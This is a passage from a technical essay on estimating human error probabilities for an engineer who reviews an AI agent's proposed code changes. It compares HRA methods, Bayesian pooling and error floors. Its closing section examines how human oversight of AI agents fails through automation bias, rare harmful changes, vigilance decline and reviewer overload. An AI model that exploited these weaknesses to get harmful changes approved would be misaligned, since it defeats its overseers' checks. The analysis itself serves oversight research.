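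Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call it incautious to combine percentiles instead of distributions. They found that this caused more prediction error with equal weights than with weights based on performance.

For the code review, the analyst would first have to give each method a distribution, and only THERP's table supplies one ready to use. The central estimates also have to be the same statistic, but THERP's is a median and SPAR-H's is a mean. Replacing THERP's median with its mean of 0.16 raises the arithmetic mean of the four values from 0.088 to about 0.10.

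### Weights from questions with known answers

Equal weights are simple, but some experts estimate better than others. The best-known way to measure this is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe as fairly demanding to carry out. The organisers ask each expert for percentiles on calibration questions from the expert's own field, to which the organisers know the answers or will learn them later.

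Each expert gets two scores. The calibration score, or statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's stated percentiles match the true values. Of twenty true values, about eighteen should fall between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles, so an expert who captures only ten is badly overconfident. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. It is needed because an expert who answered "between 0.00001 and 1" to every question about an HEP would nearly always be right, but the answers would be useless. The model combines the two scores into a weight for each expert, then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

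Thirty-three professional studies used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts in them were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. The weighted combinations beat equal weighting in all but one of the studies when the researchers tested them on the same questions that had set the weights. That test is too easy, because weights based on a dozen answers will partly reflect luck. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the others, and they report an "out-of-sample penalty" for performance weighting.

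Experience with forecasting also favours simple rules. Clemen (1989) reviewed the literature in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple combinations often perform reasonably well compared with more complex ones.

The server company could score methods the same way as experts, by having analysts use each method to predict the miss rates for several kinds of known harmful change. Existing tests of HRA methods are a poor substitute. Kirwan's thirty tasks didn't include reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, so a high weight based on them might not be justified for code review.

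### Updating a method's value with data

If the company is going to count failures, it can use them to correct the HEPs directly with Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution for the HEP before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each possible HEP. Rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior.

The beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. It runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like counts of earlier failures and successes. After $x$ failures in $n$ new opportunities, the analyst adds $x$ to $\alpha$ and $n - x$ to $\beta$, so the new mean is

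$$\frac{\alpha + x}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues used this to correct SPAR-H with results from the crews in the US study. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and chose $\beta$ so that the prior mean equalled the SPAR-H value. For a complex tube rupture with barely enough time, SPAR-H gave 0.167. One of the four crews failed by the criterion that a risk assessment would use, which raised the HEP to 0.21. Under the experimenters' criterion, which added a forty-minute limit, three crews failed and the HEP rose to 0.50. A method and its data have to define failure in the same way, and here the definition affected the result more than the starting value from SPAR-H did.

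In the other three scenarios the HEP hardly moved, and it could hardly have moved whatever the crews did. A prior with a mean of 0.001 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 carries as much weight as 500 earlier opportunities, none of which anybody observed. If all four crews had failed, the HEP would have risen only from 0.001 to 0.009. Groth and colleagues take the small change as a sign that SPAR-H agreed with the data, though they acknowledge that this kind of prior is hard to update with sparse data when the probability is low, and they suggest comparing it with other priors. *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs* (Groth, Smith and Moradi, 2018) later applied Bayesian methods to NRC's own database of simulator training.

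Suppose the server company plants ten known harmful changes among the agent's proposals and the engineer approves two. The table below shows the updated HEP for each method, using the same kind of prior for each. The last column shows the updated HEPs if the engineer instead approved 20 out of 100.

| Method | Original HEP | Reviews the prior counts as | After 2 misses in 10 | After 20 misses in 100 |
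|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | 0.02 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| CREAM | 0.07 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| THERP | 0.1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| HEART | 0.16 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Ten reviews reduce the disagreement between the methods from a factor of eight to less than three, and a hundred almost remove it. The SPAR-H estimate changes most slowly because its low value is treated as if it rested on the most experience. This extra weight results from fixing $\alpha$ at 0.5 and is not justified by anything about SPAR-H.

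Groth and colleagues mention that an analyst could also build one prior from several methods, though they don't try it. For the server company, this would be an equally weighted mixture of the four beta distributions. Its mean before any data is 0.088, the arithmetic mean. After two misses in ten, Bayes' theorem also changes the weights, because this result was less likely under SPAR-H than under the other methods. SPAR-H's weight drops from 25% to about 8%, and the pooled HEP becomes 0.16.

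The starting weights still matter with so little data. If the company had begun with 85% on SPAR-H and 5% on each of the others, the same ten reviews would have given 0.11. Zhang and Shields (2017) found a similar effect in a plate-buckling problem, where the prior probabilities they gave to rival models significantly influenced the result when they had only a few experiments.

### Modelling the methods' own errors

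An analyst who has no data on the engineer can still use Bayes' theorem by treating each method's value as an imperfect measurement of the HEP. This requires knowing how far and in which direction each method's values tend to be off, and whether the methods' errors tend to be correlated.

López Droguett and Mosleh (2008), in *Bayesian Methodology for Model Uncertainty Using Model Performance Data*, distinguish uncertainty about the values in a model from uncertainty about its structure. In SPAR-H, whether the multiplier for moderate complexity should be 2 or 3 is parameter uncertainty. Whether an analyst should multiply the factors at all is model uncertainty, which an error factor around SPAR-H's result might not include.

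A simple version of the calculation assumes that each method's value equals the true HEP multiplied by a random error. Suppose each method has an error factor of 10 and no tendency to be high or low. With no other information, the best estimate of the median is the geometric mean, 0.069. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each error on the logarithmic scale and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the pooled error is

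$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

If the four methods' errors are independent, the combined estimate has an error factor of 3.2, and the 90% range for the HEP is 0.022 to 0.22. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error factor is 6.2 and the range is 0.011 to 0.42. The estimate stays at 0.069, but the chance that the HEP is above 0.2, which would mean more than eight harmful live changes a year, rises from about 6% to 17%. Adding more methods would help very little, since at that correlation even an unlimited number would only reduce the error factor to about 5.

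Correcting for bias changes the estimate itself. If analysts knew that these methods typically gave a third of the true value for tasks like this one, they would multiply 0.069 by three and get 0.21. But nobody has the record of predictions and outcomes for code review needed to estimate that factor or the correlation.

### When averaging is justified

A modest case for averaging needs very few assumptions. On a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean is never further from the true HEP than the estimates are on average, even if they are all too low. Neyman and Roughgarden prove a related result for forecasts. If the pooling method matches the scoring rule, the pooled forecast scores at least as well as a randomly chosen expert would on average, whatever the outcome. An averaged HEP is therefore safer to use than the estimate from a method chosen at random.

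A safety case needs more than that, because it needs a value close enough to the truth to compare with a limit. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that safety analysts give combined judgements more weight than the judgement of a single expert, and ask when such judgements are valid. For HRA methods, the extra weight depends on four premises:

1. The methods estimate the same quantity.
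2. Their errors are not largely shared.
3. They do not all lean in the same direction.
4. The weights are justified.

The code review estimates don't fully meet the requirement that they describe a single quantity. The CREAM value assumes worse working conditions than the SPAR-H value, so their average describes neither situation unless the engineer spends half the time in each. The same mistake can occur within one exercise. Some of Eurocontrol's experts were confused about whether to give the probability of an error or its contribution to a failure of the whole system, and their answers still went into the geometric mean. The other premises hardly matter unless every analyst uses the same written definition of the failure and the conditions. Writing that definition takes little effort and would fix most of the problem.

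Shared errors are harder to remove. SPAR-H's developers calibrated its nominal values against THERP, so the two methods are not fully independent. The analyst could give each half weight, which raises the geometric mean only slightly, from 0.069 to 0.079. The range changes more, because three sources carry less information than four. The four values also share an error if one analyst produced them all and misunderstood how the engineer works. In that case, a second analyst using SPAR-H would add more information than the first analyst using a fifth method.

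Whether the methods err in the same direction depends on the task. If code review is as hard as the Halden events that many analysts underestimated, all four values may be too low, and no weighted average of them can exceed 0.16. If the engineer really misses half of the harmful changes, only counting misses or applying a bias correction from similar tasks could reveal it.

Even with equal weights, the combined estimate depends on which methods the analyst includes. If THERP is one of four methods, adding two more that use its numbers would raise its share of the weight from a quarter to a half. Unequal weights need evidence, and Adhikari and colleagues thought there might not be enough comparative data to determine which HRA method suits which circumstances.

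A method that fits the task badly may still deserve some weight. López Droguett and Mosleh (2014), in *Bayesian Treatment of Model Uncertainty for Partially Applicable Models*, let analysts include a model outside its intended domain, using their judgement of its credibility and applicability alongside any data on its performance. In this approach, a poor fit widens the method's error. If weights are proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, a method with an error factor of 100 gets a quarter of the weight of one with an error factor of 10. Droguett (1999), in *Methodology for the Treatment of Model Uncertainty*, had already combined assessments of applicability and of dependence between models.

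Giving a method a small weight works only if the method measures the right thing, even if badly. THERP's table for checkers could qualify, since it at least concerns missed errors. HCR/ORE doesn't qualify, because it estimates the probability of running out of time, not of misunderstanding. Its value for 24 hours was $3 \times 10^{-16}$. Including it as a fifth estimate with just 5% of the weight would lower the geometric mean from 0.069 to about 0.013, and the system would pass. Such a method should be left out of the average, and perhaps added separately as another way of failing.

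### Whether a method can have a probability

Analysts who weight the four methods at 25% each often treat the weights as probabilities, but it isn't clear what they would be probabilities of. They can't be the probabilities that each method is true, since nobody thinks, for example, that human error follows SPAR-H's eight multipliers exactly. Probabilities over a set of rivals also have to add up to 1, which only makes sense if exactly one of them must be right. The four methods don't meet that condition, because they overlap and aren't a complete list.

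Beck, in *Bayesian system identification based on probability logic*, defends the practice by redefining a model's probability as its relative plausibility within a chosen set of models. He calls the search for the true model "quixotic". Under his definition, a weight of 25% means only that SPAR-H is as plausible as each of the other three.

López Droguett and Mosleh instead give probabilities only to values of the HEP and treat the methods as sources of information about it. This avoids having to say that a method is true, but the analyst needs figures for each method's bias, spread and correlation with the others. For code review, those figures would be guesses. Beck's approach needs fewer guesses but has a different weakness.

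A method can have high relative plausibility and still be badly wrong. Suppose the company treats the four HEPs as the only possible values, plants 100 harmful changes, and sees the engineer approve 50. This result is so much more likely under HEART's 0.16 than under the other three values that Bayes' theorem gives 0.16 practically all of the weight. The pooled HEP is then 0.16, although the engineer missed half of the changes.

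The analyst can guard against this by adding a fifth possibility, that none of the methods is right and the HEP could be anything from 0 to 1. Giving it a starting weight of 1% raises the arithmetic mean only from 0.088 to 0.092. After 50 misses in 100, it would have almost all the weight, and the pooled HEP would be 0.5.

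## Choosing one number from a range

Combining methods often leaves the analyst with a range. For the code review, four methods with independent errors gave 0.022 to 0.22, or about 0.9 to 9 harmful live changes a year. The company's limit of one falls inside that range, so whether the system passes depends on which value the analyst enters in the accident model. To choose a value, the analyst has to know what the range describes and what the company is deciding.

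### What the two ends may mean

Suppose a published source gives "0.002 to 0.2" for a task like the code review, with no explanation. The two values could be the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would mean somebody was 90% sure the HEP lay between them. If the distribution is lognormal, its median is the geometric mean of the two values, 0.02. A distribution with a different shape could have the same percentiles but a different median.

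The range could also describe differences between people. In a team of ten engineers who share the reviews equally, the best might miss 0.2% of harmful changes and the worst 20%. The published range would be the same whether the other eight were as good as the best or as bad as the worst. In the first case, the team would miss about 2% of harmful changes and let 0.9 a year go live. In the second, it would miss about 18% and let 7 a year go live.

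The ends of a range are sometimes experts' bounds. An NRC study evaluated paired comparisons and direct numerical estimates as ways of getting HEPs and uncertainty bounds from experts. An expert's "highest plausible value" is a 95th percentile only if the expert was asked for one. Experts also tend to misjudge their percentiles, as the tests of Cooke's classical model showed.

Finally, a source may give an interval without a distribution, as CREAM does. Any midpoint then adds an assumption by the analyst, because the mean depends on the distribution chosen. For CREAM's opportunistic mode, which runs from 0.01 to 0.5, a uniform distribution has a mean of 0.26. A log-uniform distribution, under which the HEP is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.1 and 0.2, has a mean of 0.13. A lognormal distribution with its 5th and 95th percentiles at the two ends has a mean of 0.14.

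### Median, mean and upper percentile

For a lognormal distribution, the error factor and the median determine everything else. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the HEP,

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{error factor})}{1.645} \qquad\qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The number 1.645 appears because the 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. With a median of 0.02 and an error factor of 10, $\sigma$ is 1.40 and the mean is $0.02 \times e^{0.98}$, or about 0.053. The table repeats the calculation for other error factors, with 40 harmful proposals a year.

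| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Harmful live changes a year, using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The median is the same in every row, although an analyst with an error factor of 20 is far less certain of the estimate than one with an error factor of 3. A company that uses the median is therefore not penalised for greater uncertainty. With the mean, the system only just meets its limit at an error factor of 3 and fails to meet it at any larger error factor.

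The mean is the right choice when the company wants to know how many accidents to expect. Suppose the engineer misses either 1 harmful change in 500 or 1 in 5, and both rates are equally likely. The company should then expect either 0.08 or 8 harmful live changes a year, which averages about 4. The geometric midpoint of the two HEPs is 0.02, which gives 0.8. This is too low because the higher rate adds many more accidents than the lower rate removes.

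The main objection to the mean is that it depends heavily on the upper tail, which is usually the part of the distribution the analyst knows least about. If an expert's two bounds are really the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th, a range of 0.002 to 0.2 still has a median of 0.02, but its mean rises from 0.053 to 0.10. With the same median and an error factor of 20, more than a third of the mean comes from HEPs above 1, which are impossible. Setting those values to 1 lowers the mean from 0.105 to about 0.08. These are good reasons to state where the error factor came from and to cap the distribution at 1. I don't think they justify using the median in an accident rate, because the median avoids the problem only by ignoring how high the upper tail goes.

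The median is more useful for comparing estimates. Two analysts who want to know whether they broadly agree about a task can compare their medians, which removes the effect of their different error factors. The median also suits a decision in which an estimate three times too high is as bad as one three times too low, although that is rarely true in safety work.

The median and the mean can rank tasks differently. Suppose approving harmful code has a median error probability of 0.02 and an error factor of 20, and failing to restore a backup has a median of 0.04 and an error factor of 3. The backup failure has the higher median, but approving harmful code has the higher mean, at about 0.08 after capping, compared with 0.05 for the backup. If the two tasks are done equally often and their errors are equally harmful, the company should expect more harm from the code approvals.

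An upper percentile suits a claim about confidence. To claim 95% confidence that it will stay within its limit on average, the company needs the 95th percentile of the HEP to be 0.025 or less. With an error factor of 10, the median must then be at most 0.0025. A median of 0.02 would give only about 56% confidence. But the 95th percentile, like any deliberately cautious value, is poorly suited to comparing the engineer with the server hardware.

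A geometric midpoint is just a substitute for the median when a source gives only the ends of a range. It is good enough for a first look at which tasks might matter.

Before converting an estimate, the analyst also has to check which statistic the method supplies. SPAR-H's developers treat its result as a mean, so the 0.02 for the code review already includes the tail. An analyst who mistook it for a median and converted it to a mean with an error factor of 10 would count the tail twice and get 0.053. With that error factor, a mean of 0.02 corresponds to a median of about 0.0075.

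### Limits on very low values

Some calculated HEPs are so low that analysts replace them with a minimum value, usually because no method covers every way a person can fail. The NRC calls this completeness uncertainty and distinguishes it from parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) treats the minimum as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

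*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) suggests a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for a single human error probability (HEP), because very unlikely causes of failure matter when the HEP is very low. For example, men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An analyst can ignore that risk when the HEP is 0.01, but an HEP of one in a million is hard to believe if the operator is about as likely to die during the task. Many other unlikely causes also become relevant at that level. Whaley and colleagues expect most HEPs for actions after an accident has begun to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1.

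The example works less well for the server company. A twenty-minute review is a third of an hour, so the chance of a fatal heart attack during it is about one in three million. An engineer who collapses also approves nothing, which is harmless as long as changes need approval to go live. If the software instead approves changes automatically after twenty minutes without a response, the same collapse lets a harmful change through. How much unknown causes matter also depends on what the system does when the person does nothing.

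Whaley and colleagues also argue that having enough time doesn't guarantee that people will eventually get it right. The crew at Three Mile Island, the American plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979, had many hours and still made mistakes. When hours are available, Whaley and colleagues suggest that the analyst ask how likely somebody is to make an error that can't be undone. For the code review, deleting the only copy of a customer's data would be such an error.

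Methods apply their lower limits in different ways. NARA has several limiting values for different conditions, which replace any lower result. MERMOS, another nuclear method, adds a residual probability of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 to the total for the failures the analyst has identified. SPAR-H needs no separate rule for diagnosis, because its multipliers can't bring the probability of a diagnosis error below 0.0000125.

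American practice has varied just as much. EPRI received seven responses to an informal survey of power companies. Four reported no minimum for single failures, and the other three used minimums of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The choice rarely made a difference. At four plants belonging to one company, the minimum replaced 3 of 253 calculated HEPs.

EPRI acknowledges that none of the limits it reviewed is based on objective evidence, and it describes how they can do harm. At some reactors, operators have tens of hours and several ways to start cooling a large pool of water that absorbs the reactor's heat. Analysts typically calculate an HEP of about 1 in 100,000 for failing to start the cooling. EPRI thinks this value is arguably too high, and even an HEP this low can make the operators a significant contributor to the calculated risk because the equipment is so reliable.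 A minimum also gives a company nothing to fix, because it is a placeholder for unknown causes.

The result can also depend on how the analyst divides errors into events. If the analyst counts misunderstanding a change and blocking the wrong one as two separate events, each with a minimum probability of 0.0001, the total can't fall below about 0.0002. If the analyst counts them as one event, the total can fall to 0.0001, even though the engineer does the same work.

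One of EPRI's suggestions is to work out how high the HEP would have to be to change the decision, then assess whether a value that high is reasonable. The analyst then doesn't have to defend a particular minimum. For the server company, the critical value is 0.025, which is reasonable for a difficult review.

A minimum of 1 in 100,000 would give the company no protection. HCR/ORE gave an HEP of $3 \times 10^{-16}$ for an engineer with 24 hours. Raising that to 1 in 100,000 gives 0.0004 harmful live changes a year, so the system still passes easily. The limit has replaced an absurd number with one that has no better evidence behind it. It was meant for trained crews performing practised actions, where very low HEPs are at least possible. (NRC's suggested limit on the combined probability of several human failures in one accident is a separate rule, concerned mainly with dependence.)

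### Sixty-seven error rates from computer interfaces

Frazer-Nash's report for ONR, dated 2020 and published by ONR in 2023, gives a much higher limit. ONR had listed human reliability data for modern control rooms as a research topic, partly because of experience in other industries. In American accident statistics for 2002 to 2008, for example, aircraft with screen-based cockpits had a fatality factor of 31%, compared with 16% for those with traditional instruments.

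Frazer-Nash collected 67 error rates for people using computer interfaces by searching the literature, and did no experiments. An earlier review by Hickling and Berman supplied 21 of the 67, and 53 of the 67 were specific to nuclear power. Frazer-Nash grouped the full set into seven overlapping themes.

| Theme | Geometric mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
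| Available time | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Team performance and communication | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Procedures | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Navigation between screens | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Reading data | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Operating controls | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| All 67 error rates | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

The complexity theme covers diagnosis, decision-making and high workload, and includes results from the Halden crews. The available-time theme comes from simulated faults in which people had 0.8 to 1.6 times the normal time. The procedures theme includes skipping an operation and moving wrongly from one procedure to another. The navigation theme includes clicking icons and choosing from menus, and some of its data are from the 1980s. The data-reading theme covers alarms, status indicators and trends. The controls theme ranges from operating plant controls to typing on an on-screen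 keyboard that appeared in random positions.

The team theme has the lowest error rates, but its value of 0.005 could mislead the server company. The theme's most reliable data came from a study of people who collaborated over a network from different places, rather like staff at a software company. They had hours or days to correct their own and one another's mistakes, while the server company's engineer decides alone and the change then goes live. The theme also rests on only six error rates according to one passage of the report, and four according to another.

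The percentiles for all 67 rates describe how error rates vary across tasks, people, interfaces and studies. They don't express uncertainty about a particular task. To use 0.002 and 0.4 as the 5th and 95th percentiles for the code review, an analyst would have to treat the review as a random draw from this collection. There is no good reason to do so, because the number of rates of each kind depends on what researchers happened to study.

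Frazer-Nash often calls its central values means, but they are geometric means. The geometric mean of a lognormal distribution equals its median, so an analyst who put 0.02 into an accident model as the mean would understate the expected rate. The correct arithmetic mean is hard to determine because no single lognormal fits both the 95th percentile, which is 20 times the geometric mean, and the 5th, which is a tenth of it. An error factor of 10 gives a mean of 0.053, and an error factor of 20 gives 0.105. Using 0.02, the server company would expect 0.8 harmful live changes a year and pass, but using either of these means it would expect 2.1 or 4.2 and fail.

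Even the midpoint of the published range depends on how it is calculated. The geometric midpoint of 0.002 and 0.4 is 0.028, which gives 1.1 harmful live changes a year, just over the limit. The arithmetic midpoint is 0.2, which gives 8 a year.

Frazer-Nash tried three statistical methods to find confidence intervals for the mean of the pooled data, and all of them failed. Some intervals had upper or lower limits above 1, and some did not contain the calculated mean. Frazer-Nash attributes this to known difficulties with lognormal data, but part of the explanation may simply be that it compared intervals for the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. The percentiles imply a $\sigma$ of about 1.6. With 67 data points, one of the three methods, Cox's, should then give a 90% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.12 for the arithmetic mean. This interval correctly excludes the geometric mean of 0.02,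 which is a different average. The lower limits above 1 probably reflect a calculation mistake, since no average of probabilities can exceed 1.

Even a valid interval would not have helped the server company much. It would show how precise the average of the 67 rates is, which could be quite precise, but it would not show whether the code review is like the easy tasks or the hard ones.

The pooled distribution also has no tail below about 0.001, and Frazer-Nash suspects that this is because the experiments were too small. In a study with 100 opportunities for error, the lowest rate above zero that can be recorded is 0.01. Finding rates below 0.001 would take at least ten times as many trials as researchers have published, so the data can't show whether people using computers sometimes have error rates that low.

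Frazer-Nash compared the two sides of each distribution for signs of longer tails. For complexity, the 5th percentile is a factor of 23 below the geometric mean and the 95th is a factor of 13 above it, which Frazer-Nash interprets as a possible tail towards lower error rates. I find this unconvincing because a probability can't exceed 1. The geometric mean is 0.07, so the 95th percentile could be at most a factor of 14 above it, which left almost no room for a longer upper side.

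### Why Frazer-Nash refused a central estimate

Frazer-Nash concludes that nobody can currently justify a central HEP for a task with a computer interface without data for that system and context. This includes central values from THERP and SPAR-H. Frazer-Nash thinks CREAM or HEART might be more applicable because they cover thinking and complexity more fully, but there is too little data to support them either.

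Its strongest reason is that the published studies don't describe how hard the tasks or how complex the interfaces were, so an analyst who wants to place a new task within the range from 0.002 to 0.4 has nothing to compare it with. The causes of the errors are also uncertain, because an error rate from a study of procedures may instead reflect the difficulty of the task, which the researchers did not vary or measure. The organisations that supplied the data also seem to have already worked hard to design errors out, so a company with a worse interface could have an error rate outside the range.

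It also warns that an early estimate can do harm, because a company may stop improving an interface once it has a number to use in its safety case.

Frazer-Nash proposes that companies put a wide range into the risk model, instead of a central estimate, and see whether the conclusion changes. Yet one version of the range, from 0.002 to 1, has a central estimate of 0.02, even though the report rejects central estimates. The two positions are compatible only if 0.02 is a starting point for exploring the range and not a value that anyone claims to be right. It is also the easiest number in the report to quote out of context, and the server company would pass if it used it.

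Elsewhere in the report the lower end is 0.001, which is Frazer-Nash's judgement of the best reliability that the literature could support. The value of 0.002 is the 5th percentile of the pooled data. The difference hardly matters to the server company, because an HEP of 0.002 gives 0.08 harmful live changes a year and 0.001 gives 0.04, both well within its limit. An HEP of 1, at the upper end, gives 40 a year.

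A simpler approach is to set every human error probability to 1. If the system is still safe enough, Frazer-Nash sees no need for a finer analysis. The server company would exceed its limit, because its automated test misses one harmful change in ten and four a year would go live. It could meet the limit without relying on the engineer if the test missed no more than one harmful change in 40. Frazer-Nash accepts that this approach can be too blunt, because it doesn't show which human errors most need attention.

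For companies that want more detail, the paper separates thinking from simple actions. The pooled error rates for complexity, time and teamwork have a geometric mean of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for procedures, navigation, reading and controls. The paper suggests the following ranges, based on these means and on the general view among HRA specialists that thinking is less reliable than acting.

| Kind of task | Suggested range | Harmful live changes a year |
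|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.1 to 1 | 4 to 40 |
| Thinking, with support proven in practical trials | 0.01 to 1 | 0.4 to 40 |
| Simple action | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.04 to 4 |

The last column applies the ranges to the server company. Code review is mostly thinking, so without proven support the company would exceed its limit even at the best end of the range. The range for simple actions covers pressing the intended button, not deciding which button to press, so it doesn't apply to the review decision even though approving a change takes one click. For the middle row, Frazer-Nash requires trials showing that the support works, a design at least as good as those behind the data, and formal studies to find and reduce errors.

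The lower ends of the ranges for cognitive tasks rest on judgement as well as data. Some of the pooled rates for these tasks were below 0.01, but Frazer-Nash considered them marginal because they came from unusually favourable conditions, such as automated prompts or days to recover from an error. Setting those results aside is reasonable for a cautious range.

Frazer-Nash's broadest conclusion is that there is no general justification for an HEP below 0.001 where a computer interface is involved. This limit is a hundred times higher than the minimum Whaley and colleagues suggest to allow for unusual causes of failure. Frazer-Nash's limit reflects the scarcity of measured data, so a company with data from its own interface could justify a lower value.

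None of this is regulatory policy. According to its *Regulatory Research Register*, ONR commissions research partly to get independent advice and understand emerging subjects. Its expectations of companies are in its Safety Assessment Principles and its guides for inspectors. Frazer-Nash wrote its proposals in a similar form and recommended further work on fitting them into the existing principles. An assessor could therefore cite the 0.001 limit as a reason to ask for evidence, but not as a rule that a company has broken.

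The server company could settle the matter by counting its own engineer's mistakes. If the engineer caught all of 119 planted harmful changes, the company could be 95% confident that the HEP for changes of that kind was below 0.025. To be equally confident that it was below 0.001, the company would need the engineer to catch all of about 3,000.

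## Whether the estimates apply to people overseeing AI systems

A trial with 119 planted changes would measure how often the server company's engineer misses similar changes under similar conditions. The values from THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM are based on work much less like the engineer's. They come from industrial plant tasks, simulator runs and older experiments, or from experts' judgement about such work. An analyst who applies them to AI oversight assumes that someone reviewing an agent's work fails about as often as people did in those tasks and experiments.

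### What the original tasks had in common

A Halden crew facing a broken steam generator tube had trained together for that kind of accident and followed a written procedure. The fault was physical, so it raised the radiation readings whether or not anyone was watching, and the instruments that displayed those readings were independent of the fault.

The engineer has a checklist, but no procedure can settle whether new code is sound. A harmful change may be unlike any earlier one, and much of the information about it, including the description of its purpose, comes from the agent that wrote it.

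Besides reviewing finished work, a person overseeing an AI system may approve an agent's next step, such as sending a file, or watch a running agent for misconduct that might never happen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring from intervening. It also distinguishes between taking over from a system that has failed and detecting that its output is wrong. Taking over is fairly similar to control-room work, but detecting wrong output is less so because the system may appear to be working normally.

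Some of the differences favour the engineer. No alarm is sounding, and the engineer can test the code, ask a colleague or leave the decision until tomorrow. A borrowed HEP could therefore be too high for a careful review of a small change. Most of the other differences suggest that a borrowed HEP would be too low.

### Trust in an agent that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. The engineer makes an error of commission by accepting the agent's claim that a change is harmless when the code shows otherwise.

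Most of the controlled evidence is from medicine. In one trial that Stein reviews, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, and the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. In another, clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice included explanations, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without any advice. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

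The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to apply to the engineer. The doctors' error rate rose from 43% to 52%, an increase of nine percentage points or a factor of 1.2. Suppose the engineer would miss 2% of harmful changes without the agent's influence. Multiplying by 1.2 gives an HEP of 0.024, or 0.97 harmful live changes a year, just within the company's limit of one. Adding nine percentage points gives an HEP of 0.11, or 4.4 a year. The trial can't show which calculation applies to a task that people usually get right.

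The engineer may also be more exposed than the clinicians who gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. The engineer sees the agent's proposal first, and so has no independent judgement to defend.

Asking engineers how they would behave is a poor way to measure the bias. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then shut one down in a simulator. HRA analysts often interview staff about their work, so an error probability estimated from interviews will probably be too low where trust in a machine matters.

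### Rare harmful changes

In the company's trial year, one proposal in 1,000 was harmful. The HEP formula doesn't include this rate, but the rate can still affect how the engineer reads proposals.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments reduced the effect by letting people correct answers they had given too quickly, so haste seems to be part of the cause. Reading code is much slower than searching an image, so the fourfold increase may not carry over. But if the effect exists for code, an error probability measured where faults are common will be too low for a company where they are rare.

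The effect can occur even when engineers are diligent. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. If half of all changes are harmful, a change with the sign is harmful 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, that falls to less than 2%. An engineer who has investigated fifty such signs and found nothing may reasonably stop investigating, and will then approve most of the harmful changes.

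The length of a watch also affects error rates. In his studies of radar watch-keeping in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people detected fewer rare signals as a session went on, with much of the decline in the first half hour. An engineer who reads one change at a time and takes breaks is partly protected from this decline. Somebody who watches an agent's activity log all day for signs of misconduct has a job much closer to the radar operator's, so an HEP based on short, active tasks would probably be too low for them.

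### More work than a person can read or judge

If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, forty harmful changes a year imply about 40,000 proposals. Reviewing each for twenty minutes would take 13,300 hours a year, or about eight full-time engineers. A single engineer would have about two and a half minutes per change. If the median response time is five minutes, the figure invented for the earlier example, HCR/ORE would give a probability of 0.84 that the engineer doesn't finish in time. The method can represent this problem, but only if the analyst notices that the "ordinary conditions" in the other calculations assumed a much larger staff.

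Reading everything an agent did can take longer than twenty minutes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

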